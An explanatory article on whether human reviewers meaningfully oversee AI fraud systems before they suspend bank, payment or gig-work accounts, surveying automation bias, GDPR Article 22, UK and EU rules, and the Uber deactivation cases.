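# Human review before AI fraud systems suspend accounts: decision support, automated decisions and automation bias

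## From fraud score to suspended account: who makes the decision

Banks, payment firms and work platforms such as delivery and ride-hailing apps use statistical models to look for fraud among their account holders. These models produce a fraud score, an estimate of how likely an account or transaction is to be fraudulent. When the score crosses a threshold the firm has set, the system flags the account, which can leave the account holder unable to spend money, receive wages or take jobs. Many firms have a human reviewer check the flag before that happens. How much this protects the account holder depends largely on what happens if the reviewer does nothing, and on whether the reviewer ever departs from what the system proposes.

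### One flagged account

In this invented example, a payment service has 1,000,000 accounts. One belongs to Ana, a self-employed decorator whose customers pay her through it. In a single week she replaces her phone, receives €4,000 from a new customer and, an hour later, sends €3,500 to a supplier she has never paid before. She has done nothing wrong, but money that arrives from a stranger and leaves within the hour is also typical of a mule account, which criminals use to pass on stolen funds.

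Software gathers data on the new device, the two payments, the age of the account, and the history of the other parties to the payments. Staff chose these inputs long ago, and nobody is looking at Ana in particular. The model turns the data into a fraud score of 0.93. This is above the threshold of 0.90, which staff also chose, so the software flags Ana's account. The flag is a false positive, meaning that the account holder has committed no fraud, but nobody at the service knows that yet.

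So far the system has ranked Ana's account as suspicious but has not acted on it. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, separates ranking cases from the authority to act on them, because a model can rank well while the firm has too little recent evidence to let it act alone. Routing rules link a case's score to an action. In the arrangement Deng describes, the firm sets two thresholds so that low-scoring events are approved automatically, ambiguous ones go to an analyst and high-scoring ones are blocked automatically. The bank workflow in *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) adds a rule engine, which combines the score with business considerations, and first alerts the customer. A specialist takes over if the customer does not answer or the case does not qualify for the automated path. Whether any employee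 sees Ana's case therefore depends on rules written in advance.

An analyst who does see Ana's flag has traditionally had to investigate it by hand. *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on credit card fraud, describes analysts who receive every transaction above a threshold and a random selection of others, and whose findings usually go back into the detection rules or the training data. If the analyst wrongly confirms the flag, Ana may lose her account, and the next model may be trained on her case as an example of fraud.

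AI now does part of this investigation too. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) notes that vendors increasingly present AI agents, programs built on language models that call other software tools, as a way to gather evidence and summarise cases. Meta goes further with a system for finding business advertising accounts that an intruder has taken over, described in *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026). An earlier classifier supplies a score. An agent then works through a reviewer's checklist, using 31 tools to look up details such as the age of a web domain or a change in payment patterns. A separate stage of learned rules and probabilities produces the verdict, which takes effect automatically. Humans review only a subset of managed accounts, where a false positive would do a real business the most damage.

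Whether a person or software makes the decision, software restricts Ana's account and sends her the notice, probably from a template. She can then appeal. If a person reads her appeal, that may be the first time anyone at the service has looked at her case.

### What the restriction takes away

Firms use words like "freeze", "lock" and "deactivation" loosely. It is more useful to sort restrictions by what brings them to an end.

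A temporary hold is a short, reversible restriction on a payment or an account while someone checks the facts, and it expires after a set time. If the service holds only Ana's €3,500 payment, her supplier has to wait, but she can still buy groceries. A suspension blocks the use of an account until someone decides to restore it. Ana cannot access her balance or receive payments from customers, and this continues indefinitely if nobody takes up her case. Termination closes the account permanently. Ana has to find another provider, and a record of suspected fraud may make that harder.

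Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, has rules for several responses to suspected fraud, from holding a single payment to cutting a customer off from Pix. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) describes them as background to a simulator of payment fraud. The paying bank may hold a suspicious outgoing payment for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, and the receiving bank may block a suspicious incoming payment for up to 72 hours. A bank may also mark its own customer if it has good grounds to suspect fraud, and it must then reject every Pix payment to or from that customer, apart from returns. For someone who lives on Pix payments into that one bank, this amounts to a suspension. The marking lasts five years, but since September 2026 the customer has been able to contest it and get a decision within seven days.

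### Four stages and four designs

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) helps designers describe how much of a task a machine does. It divides the task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent.

Fraud systems nearly always automate the first two stages, but their designs differ in the last two. The right-hand column is the most important one in the table below.

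| Design | Who selects the decision | Who carries it out | Result if no human acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score shown only | The reviewer | Software, on the reviewer's order | Account stays open |
| Suspension recommended | Software proposes, the reviewer accepts or rejects | Software, after the reviewer confirms | Account stays open |
| Suspension unless a human objects in time | Software, subject to the reviewer's veto | Software, when time runs out | Account suspended |
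| Suspension at once | Software | Software, immediately | Account suspended |

If the system only shows a reviewer the fraud score, it provides decision support, meaning that a human makes the decision and uses the AI output as one input. Ana's reviewer sees her score of 0.93 and her payment history and must decide what to do. If the system suspends her account immediately, that is an automated decision, meaning one that takes effect without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when the reviewer has the evidence, competence, time and authority to change the outcome.

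The two designs in the middle of the table are harder to classify. Suppose a service with a veto window gives reviewers four hours to object, and Ana's case arrives on a Friday evening behind 300 others. If nobody opens it within four hours, the system suspends her account, and the log records that her case was open to human review the whole time. When there are too few reviewers, such a service suspends people whose cases nobody has read. Pix also gives analysts a deadline, but Zeimarani and colleagues explain that a held payment goes through if no one resolves the alert in time. A shortage of reviewers therefore lets some fraud through.

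Automating the earlier stages also limits what the reviewer can do later. A reviewer who works from an agent's summary sees only the evidence the agent fetched, which may be very little. Across 330 reviews at Meta, Palma and colleagues counted a median of one tool call per account, since the first piece of evidence often settled the matter. A reviewer who confirms such a summary formally selects the decision, but from very few options.

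Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, accept that scales of this type may poorly describe what operators do in complex systems. The table classifies designs, but two firms can run the same design quite differently.

### Why the label does not settle the matter

Suppose Ana's service has bought a product sold as decision support. It recommends suspensions, which take effect only when a reviewer clicks "confirm." The reviewer gets 200 recommendations a day and confirms all of them. If the software acted alone, the same 200 people would lose their accounts, so the reviewer only delays the suspensions.

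The error rate makes it hard to believe that the reviewer agrees with the system because the system is right, although a high rate of agreement does not prove that the review is meaningless. Palma and colleagues report that, on 397 difficult accounts, Meta's full system marked 74 as taken over by an intruder, and expert reviewers judged that 41 of those were not. A reviewer who confirmed all 74 would have been wrong more often than right. These accounts were chosen for their difficulty, so the share of errors in ordinary traffic may be much lower, but a firm most needs a reviewer for difficult cases.

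The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it argues that when people accept an output mainly because a system produced it, the process is in effect automated. The tendency to accept outputs this way, without enough checking, is called automation bias, and the EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for the result. It gives the example of the police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation and frequently followed the tool. The EDPS says that where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that its system is automated and design the oversight to match.

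Reviewers may also go along with a system they doubt because, as the EDPS mentions, they fear overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. In fraud work, that fear probably makes them more likely to confirm suspensions. An analyst who releases an account that is then used to steal a pensioner's savings will hear about it, but one who wrongly confirms Ana's suspension may never learn of the mistake.

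Organisations can believe in good faith that a person makes their decisions when the process is in effect automated. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke with 30 employers about automated hiring between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers, a legal publisher, the ICO concluded that many of those using such tools "are likely relying on solely automated decisions" without realising it. The same mistake is easy to make in fraud control, because in both fields organisations put a person at the end of a long automated process and assume that this person's presence makes the decision a human one.

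Sometimes the confusion is about which decision the human makes. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO warns that a firm that misidentifies the decision can more easily misjudge whether a human took part at the right point. For example, a payment service might freeze Ana's account automatically, call that a precaution, and point to the careful human review that comes before any termination. But no human reviewed the freeze, even though it stops her from paying her rent.

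### Review before and review after

In prior review, a person assesses the case before the suspension takes effect, whereas review on request happens afterwards, if the account holder asks for it. Firms can describe both as "human review", but they protect people to very different degrees.

If a person reviews the case before the account is suspended, Ana may never know that the system flagged her. If review happens only on request, she has already lost the use of her money, and she has to notice the restriction, understand the notice, find the right form and contest an accusation that she may not be able to see in full. People who give up along the way get no review. The reviewer's decision also changes, from whether to suspend the account to whether to admit that the firm was wrong to suspend it.

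The ICO's draft guidance on UK data protection law, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), requires human involvement to come before the firm applies the decision to a person. In one example, a bank sets credit limits by algorithm, and an employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO considers that this process lacks meaningful human involvement. In another example, it says an automated freeze on a bank account over suspected fraud can count as a significant decision because of its effect on the person's finances.

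A firm can offer both kinds of review, and the European Union's Platform Work Directive contains elements of both for people who find work through apps. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) describes the directive as a ban on "firing by algorithm". The Brussels Times's *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* also lists access to human review of significant decisions and the ability to contest them. Only four member states had met the 2 December 2026 deadline for national laws, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), so few workers could rely on these rules at that point.

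### Innocent people cut off, fraud that continues

False positives can far outnumber the frauds that a system misses. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) reports 289,124 false positives against 4,741 missed frauds for the card system of BBVA, a Spanish bank, or about 61 to one. Each missed fraud cost roughly €26, against €1.10 for a false positive. A wrongly declined card payment often costs little, but a suspended account is a heavier loss, particularly for someone whose income arrives through it. Human Rights Watch lists arbitrary deactivations, alongside low pay, among the harms that gig workers suffer. Ordinary changes in how an account is used can trigger a false positive. At Meta, 32 of the 41 accounts that the full system wrongly marked showed what Palma and colleagues call benign shifts, such as a business starting to advertise in another language or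 country.

Delaying a suspension for human review can also harm fraud victims. In a Brazilian case that Zeimarani and colleagues take from central bank training material, stolen money left the first mule accounts two to four minutes after it arrived, and R$863,000 went through four transfers in under five hours. A reviewer who opens such a case hours later is too late to stop the first transfers. Once the money has moved, the victim is unlikely to recover it. In 2025 the Pix recovery mechanism returned about 9% of the value of fraud claims that banks had accepted.

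Human review doesn't remove the trade-off between missing hijacked accounts and wrongly marking legitimate ones. Compared with the agent alone, Meta's decision stage wrongly marked 97 fewer accounts but missed 13 more intrusions. Trained human reviewers agreed with the experts on 84% of the same 397 accounts. They found about half of the hijacked accounts, and about half of the accounts they marked were in fact hijacked. The system's overall score was slightly higher than theirs, but the difference was too small to be meaningful.

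The need for speed is a good reason to let a machine place a hold within seconds. It is a much weaker reason to let the machine suspend an account indefinitely, because the hold stops the money and gives a person time to review the case. This reasoning works best for a single payment. A hijacked advertising account can keep running fraudulent campaigns in its owner's name until the firm locks the whole account. Even a short hold then stops an innocent business from advertising while it waits for someone to review the case.

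## When the law requires a human to decide

Some laws require a person to decide before a firm suspends an account. Others let software suspend it and give the account holder a right to human review afterwards. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, combines the two approaches. It prohibits automated decisions in principle but allows them in three situations, where people can still ask for human review.

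### The test in Article 22

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), set out three conditions that must all be met for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. There must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

The Court gave "decision" a broad meaning. The GDPR does not define the word, but under its recitals (the explanatory passages that accompany the binding text), a decision may include a "measure". They give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If Ana's payment service freezes her account and calls this a precaution, the label is unlikely to take the freeze outside Article 22.

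"Solely" is harder to interpret, because the GDPR does not specify how much a human must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated. Ana's fraud score is a form of profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates a person's characteristics, such as reliability or behaviour. Article 22 does not forbid profiling itself, so the service may score all 1,000,000 of its accounts. The article does not apply if a reviewer then studies Ana's file and reaches an independent decision, but a court could well conclude that the decision was solely automated if the reviewer clicks "confirm" on every case. Dutch judges have already applied Article 22 to drivers whom Uber cut off for suspected fraud.

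Suspending Ana's account easily has a significant effect on her. Whether holding one payment does is less clear. Delaying a payment to her supplier by an hour probably doesn't have a significant effect, but delaying her rent by three days might.

The CJEU held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, even though it is worded as a "right", so Ana does not have to invoke it. A firm that takes a forbidden decision breaks the law even if the account holder never complains.

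### Three exceptions, and no general one for fraud

A firm may take an automated decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

Ana's service would probably rely on the contract exception. It could argue that it cannot run a payment account safely unless it can stop suspicious activity at once. That argument supports an immediate hold better than an indefinite suspension. Lawyers also disagree about whether an automated decision can be "necessary" when a human could have made it, and the EU may rewrite the exception for this reason.

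Recital 71 mentions fraud only in connection with legal authorisation, listing "fraud and tax-evasion monitoring and prevention" among the purposes for which a law may allow automated decisions. A firm still needs a law that authorises the decision and contains safeguards for the people affected, so the recital alone does not exempt its fraud work. A general duty to fight fraud may not be enough. The CJEU added that a national law of this kind cannot set aside the GDPR's other requirements, such as accuracy and a lawful basis for using the data.

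Consent is the least promising of the three. Ana would have to agree explicitly, and a service that refuses an account to anyone who does not agree will struggle to show that she had a free choice.

If a firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, the CJEU requires that law to provide the same three rights, and measures to reduce errors and correct inaccurate data. The firm must also give the person meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 22 places tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

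Unless an exception applies, a person has to decide whether to suspend Ana before the suspension takes effect. Under an exception, the service may suspend her first and have a person review the decision when she asks.

### When the score itself is the decision

The credit case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to disclose the individual factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the lending decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

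The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. On those facts, the score played a determining role, even though the bank formally made the decision.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, and OQ could not demand an explanation from it. The article might apply to the bank, but the bank could not give her the explanation either, because it generally does not know how the agency calculates a score.

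Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary website, points out that it was less clear that a SCHUFA score was a decision at all, and that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. Because the ruling relied on that description, a firm whose staff often depart from the score would present a different case. The Court did not say what share of decisions must follow the score for the ruling to apply.

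Suppose Ana's service buys its fraud scores from an outside vendor, and its reviewers confirm all 200 recommendations based on those scores each day. This looks very much like what the German banks did. The CJEU was dealing with creditworthiness, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to fraud, but it would have no obvious reason to refuse. In *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the law firm Bristows reads the ruling as bringing service providers that generate a score or probability value within Article 22. If reviewers instead investigated each case and released 80 of the 200 accounts, the vendor would have a much better argument that people were deciding.

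It also matters whether the vendor is a controller or a processor under data protection law. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles data on a controller's behalf. SCHUFA was a controller and passed its scores to other controllers. A fraud vendor that pools data from many clients and decides how to score people is in a similar position. A vendor that only runs the payment service's model on the service's instructions is probably a processor, in which case the service is responsible for the whole process. If the service builds and runs the model itself, the SCHUFA ruling adds little, and the question is whether the service's own decision was automated.

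A vendor caught by the ruling needs one of the three exceptions for itself. It has no contract with Ana, but it could argue that her contract with the payment service is enough, because Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller". She could also ask the vendor to explain the logic behind her score. Clients can turn a score into a decision even if the vendor sold it as "advice only", so vendors have a legal reason to care how often their clients' reviewers override a recommendation.

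### The UK: automated unless restricted

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU. *Automated decision-making*, section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. The new articles largely reverse the default, so a UK firm may take a significant decision by software alone unless a specific restriction applies, but it must provide safeguards.

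Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it, a definition that was missing from the GDPR. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was the product of profiling. A fraud reviewer's involvement is therefore less likely to count as meaningful if they see little beyond the score.

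Article 22B limits automated decisions that use sensitive data. It also restricts how firms can use a legal basis that is attractive for fraud work. UK law recognises certain public-interest purposes, including preventing and detecting crime, as automatically legitimate reasons to use personal data, so a firm relying on one does not have to weigh its interest against the person's rights. Article 22B forbids a firm to rely on this basis for a significant automated decision. If Ana's service wants software to suspend her, it needs a different basis, such as an ordinary legitimate interest, which requires it to consider the effect on her.

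Article 22C requires the service to give Ana information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Private firms, including banks, have no exemption for fraud checks. The same Act lets police and other law-enforcement bodies withhold these safeguards where they would prejudice the prevention or detection of crime, but the body must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

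The Act uses a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives a human no opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. A four-hour veto window would pass this test because someone could have intervened, even if nobody opened Ana's case. Under Article 22A, the service would have to show that someone was meaningfully involved, which it could not do if nobody had opened the case.

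### What the ICO counts as involvement

A UK firm can avoid the Article 22C safeguards by showing that a human was meaningfully involved, so the meaning of that phrase is important. In its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO lists what the human should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision
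- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO expects the reviewer to apply these criteria to every decision about a person, and the firm to record how the reviewer was involved. It says occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked cases have no human involvement. If Ana's service suspends 200 accounts a day and a reviewer examines one in 20, ten people get a human decision and the other 190 get an automated one. The checks may still help the service find faults in its model, but they do not change the legal position of those 190 people.

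Under the ICO's timing rule, human involvement counts only if it comes before the firm applies the decision, so a firm cannot use a later appeal to show that the original decision was human. Not every UK suspension needs prior review, however, because the law allows automated ones.

It also doesn't help that staff designed the system, because the ICO says design comes too early to influence what happens to a particular person. The ICO does accept that software sometimes only applies a rule that a human has already set, as when a shop decides which payment cards it takes and the till accepts or rejects them. But Ana's case is much closer to the ICO's example of a lettings platform that rates would-be tenants on their payment history and behaviour, and treats the result as a decision. Her service might argue that its 0.90 threshold is a preset rule because staff chose it, but the threshold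 has to be applied to a score, and that score is the model's evaluation of Ana.

The guidance also gives an example of sufficient human involvement. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The manager can see and understand the evidence, which is just a list of arrival times. A fraud score of 0.93 is harder for a reviewer to assess, and the ICO warns that reviewers can find complex profiling difficult to explain or challenge.

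The ICO gives freezing a bank account as an example of a potentially significant decision. The effect will vary, since some customers have a second account and others have rent due that day. The ICO says a firm should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it can confidently tell which customers will be significantly affected. A payment service that knows only what passes through its own accounts will rarely be able to do this.

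The March text is a draft, so the ICO could still change the criteria. They are also the regulator's interpretation and do not have the force of legislation. Article 22D allows the government, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations specifying when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

### Laws for people who work through apps

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further than either version of Article 22. Article 10(5) requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of a person who works through a digital labour platform, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. It contains no exception for contracts, consent or suspected fraud. The directive covers self-employed couriers and drivers as well as employees, but it does not cover Ana, because she finds her own customers and the payment service does not organise her work.

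A platform that suspects a courier of fraud may want software to lock the account for an hour while someone checks the facts. Under the GDPR, it could argue that such a short lock has no significant effect. But Article 10(5) covers decisions to "restrict" an account, however long the restriction lasts, so an automatic lock appears to breach it. The platform could still hold a single suspicious payout, since that is not clearly a restriction on the account, but a courier who relies on each payout for living expenses might call it equivalent harm.

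Article 10 also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee automated systems and to give them the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms must not dismiss or discipline these employees for doing the job, which addresses the fear of overruling the system that the EDPS describes among reviewers. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how individual decisions taken or supported by automated systems affect the people who work through the platform. But Article 10(5) does not define what it means for a human to "take" a decision, and a platform whose staff confirm every recommendation would no doubt claim to comply. Article 11 adds a separate right to an explanation and a review after the decision.

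The directive's main weakness for now is that it depends on national laws, and most member states missed the deadline for passing them. In those countries, a courier generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private platform and has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR or existing employment law.

Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance took effect on 1 January 2025 and covers people who do delivery and similar jobs through larger apps. A company must have a reasonable written policy, investigate fairly before it deactivates a worker, and put deactivations through human review. In a fraud case, the review is meant to establish whether the worker committed the fraud. The company must also normally give 14 days' notice, but it may skip this for "egregious misconduct", which includes intentionally causing economic harm. Most fraud would fit that description, so a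 worker accused of fraud can lose access at once.

California's privacy regulator has the most precise definition of human involvement. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology require a human reviewer to:

1. know how to interpret and use the technology's output
2. review and analyse that output and any other relevant information
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

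If any of these is missing, the business is using the technology in place of human decision-making. The regulations apply to significant decisions, including those about financial services and work. Decisions about work include suspending or terminating independent contractors. Many fraud teams would have trouble with the second part of the definition, because a reviewer who looks only at the score has not analysed the other relevant information.

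Failing the definition does not make the decision illegal in California, but the business must tell people about the technology and generally let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision, so human review often happens only on request. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply, and they may withhold details that would help fraudsters. California's privacy law does not apply to personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. This leaves a large gap for banks and payment firms, so a courier is more likely to benefit from the rules than a bank customer.

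### The EU AI Act treats banks and work platforms differently

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, most of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. A fraud model that can lock customers out of their accounts is therefore generally not high-risk, even though the same bank's credit model is.

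The fraud exception applies only to the creditworthiness category. Annex III also has an employment category, which covers AI that monitors workers' behaviour or makes decisions affecting the terms or termination of a work relationship. That category has no fraud exception. If a delivery platform uses a model to decide which couriers to suspend for fake deliveries, the system probably falls within the employment category, even if the platform's engineers call it fraud detection. No court has yet considered the fraud exception and the employment category together, so this reading is untested.

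Article 14, on human oversight, applies to high-risk systems and names automation bias explicitly. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of this bias, and disregard or override the output. Firms using them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties are useful, but they mostly concern what overseers are able to do, and they do not require a human to make each decision. Article 14 sets a stricter rule for one use, remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. There is no equivalent rule for suspending a worker. Even a reviewer who is aware of automation bias can give in to it at the end of a long shift.

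Firms have more time to prepare. The EU adopted a package of changes to its AI rules on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Barczentewicz (2026) writes in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the package delays the duties for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Before that date, a courier cannot rely on Article 14 of the AI Act, although Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

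### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

The same reform programme, the Digital Omnibus, may also change the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22, which the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces. The new wording would replace the "right not to be subject" to an automated decision with a statement that such a decision may be taken only under one of the three exceptions. This change on its own might have little effect.

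The more important change would let a decision count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, a regulator can argue that Ana's suspension did not have to be automated because an analyst could have handled it. The new wording would remove that argument. The service would still have to show that the suspension was necessary for the contract, and Ana would keep her right to human intervention because the proposal does not change that part of the article.

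Supporters of the reform want legal certainty. A human could take almost any decision given enough time, so under a strict reading the contract exception would rarely apply. Barczentewicz, whose think tank, the International Center for Law & Economics, submitted comments on the reform, considers this the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22. Fraud supports his view, because a payment firm that has to wait for an analyst may lose the money before the review happens.

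European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, argues the opposing case in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), warning that firms could justify automated decisions more easily wherever there is a contract. Bank customers, couriers and payment app users all have contracts, so the exception could cover most of the people Article 22 was meant to protect. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) raises the same concern about automated decisions in high-stakes contexts.

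EDRi has the better argument on account suspensions, because the need for speed justifies a hold but not an indefinite closure. The Commission's draft may support this view. Under its recital on Article 22, firms should choose the less intrusive option when several automated solutions are equally effective. A short hold is less intrusive than a suspension, so a service that could stop the fraud with a hold might have to use one. However, the recital compares automated options only with each other, not with a human decision.

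The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have changed their position on the proposal more than once. In February 2026 they circulated a draft that dropped it, as reported by EDRi and by the German news site netzpolitik.org in *Datenschutz-Reform*. By May they had brought back a rewritten version. Barczentewicz describes it as a compromise that restores the "right not to be subject" in the article and moves the contract clarification to a recital, where it carries less legal weight. The May text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), includes a recital under which a firm may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. The compromise would also have the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, specify criteria for Article 22. Barczentewicz dislikes this because he thinks the Board reads the GDPR too broadly.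 Account holders could benefit if the Board used those criteria to explain what counts as human involvement.

Germany and Poland led a group of states that blocked a compromise text at the end of June, according to EDRi. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Summaries by the Society for Computers & Law and by the law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Digital Rulebook* (2026), cover the definition of personal data, research, cookies and breach reports. They do not mention Article 22, so the May wording may not have survived.

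Talks with the European Parliament can begin only after its members agree on their own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments by the summer, and Barczentewicz, in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, expected negotiations to run into 2027. The existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply until a new law takes effect.

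| Law | Who is covered | Prior review or review on request | In force or pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | People whose data a firm handles under EU law | Prior human decision, unless a contract, law or explicit consent allows automation; then review on request | In force |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | People whose data a firm handles under UK law | Review on request for most automated decisions | In force since 5 February 2026 |
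| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | People who work through digital labour platforms in the EU | Prior: a human must take the decision | National laws due 2 December 2026; four states on time |
| Seattle deactivation ordinance | People who work through larger apps, mainly in delivery | Prior investigation as a rule; no advance notice needed for egregious misconduct | In force since 1 January 2025 |
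| California rules on automated decisions | Consumers and workers, but not data under the federal financial privacy law | Opt-out, or appeal to a human on request | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People subject to high-risk systems, probably including platform workers; financial fraud detection is outside the credit category | Neither: firms must make human oversight possible | Annex III duties start 2 December 2027 |
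| Digital Omnibus changes to Article 22 | Same people as the GDPR | The Commission's version would allow more automated decisions, with review on request | Pending |

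## Cases in which review was missing or nominal

Uber told Dutch judges that two employees had to agree before it removed a driver for fraud. A court accepted this in 2021 as proof that humans had made the decisions, but a higher court applying the same law, Article 22 of the GDPR, did not accept it in 2023. By then the drivers were disputing Uber's description of its review, and Uber had to support it with evidence.

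The Uber rulings concern only a few drivers. Two American banks and the state of Michigan used automated fraud checks on a much larger scale, and their cases better show how many people such systems can harm.

### Two rulings in 2021 that left the review untested

Drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud brought two separate cases in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. In the earlier judgment, dated 24 February 2021 according to the Dutch law blog Zwenneblog (2022), the court held that Uber had removed the drivers by solely automated decisions. It gave the company a week to restore their accounts and ordered it to pay €3,536.89 in costs. The court did not publish the judgment until 14 April, which some accounts, such as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), give as the date of the order.

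Five of these drivers were British and one was Dutch (Butler, 2021, *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process*). They said Uber had relied on mistaken information from its technology and had never given them proper evidence of fraud. Uber had not defended the case. It said it had learned of the proceedings only the week before, and it dismissed the default judgment as "automatic and not considered", according to IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says*. The court heard only the drivers' side and had little opportunity to find out what human review Uber did, so the judgment is weak evidence that there was none.

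Uber did appear in the other case, brought by four drivers, and won on 11 March 2021. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* summarises the procedure Uber described. Software looked for possible fraud and sent a signal to a specialised team. The team investigated the facts of each case, using internal protocols and its own experience, and Uber deactivated an account only if two team members agreed. The court concluded that there had been meaningful human intervention.

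In principle, this is a stronger safeguard than many firms offer, because one doubtful reviewer can keep an account open. However, the court had not checked whether the team worked this way. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, explain that under Dutch civil procedure a statement counts as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's account of its team. The first court had heard no defence from Uber, and neither court examined what a reviewer had done with a particular driver's file.

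If both of Uber's reviewers in the March case started from the same fraud signal and expected it to be right, the second review would have added little. Gellert and colleagues thought at the time that the case was "clear-cut" because a whole team had taken the decisions, but a team can approve decisions without checking them as easily as one person can.

The Amsterdam court also ruled in March 2021 on Ola, a competitor of Uber, whose software imposed a financial penalty on a driver when it classified a ride as invalid. The court held that this was an automated decision with a significant effect, because the penalty affected the driver's rights under the contract, and it ordered Ola to explain the main criteria. An automated decision can therefore fall under Article 22 even when the driver keeps the account and loses only part of a payment.

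### The evidence missing in 2023

The four drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided in favour of three of them. *Uber judgment*, by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, sets out how each driver fared. Uber again described a two-step process in which software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two members of the risk team then made the decision. Their protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud.

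The software looked for patterns such as a driver repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time, which may indicate "cancellation fraud" (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). The pattern can also have an innocent explanation, such as a faulty phone or several passengers in a row not turning up, and a reviewer would need more than the cancellation record to distinguish these from fraud.

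The court wanted evidence that the reviewers had done this work. Several things were missing:

- **Influence on the outcome.** Uber did not explain how its employees had affected the decisions about the three drivers.
- **Qualifications.** Uber had not made clear what qualifications the employees had, as TaxiPoint, a trade publication, reports.
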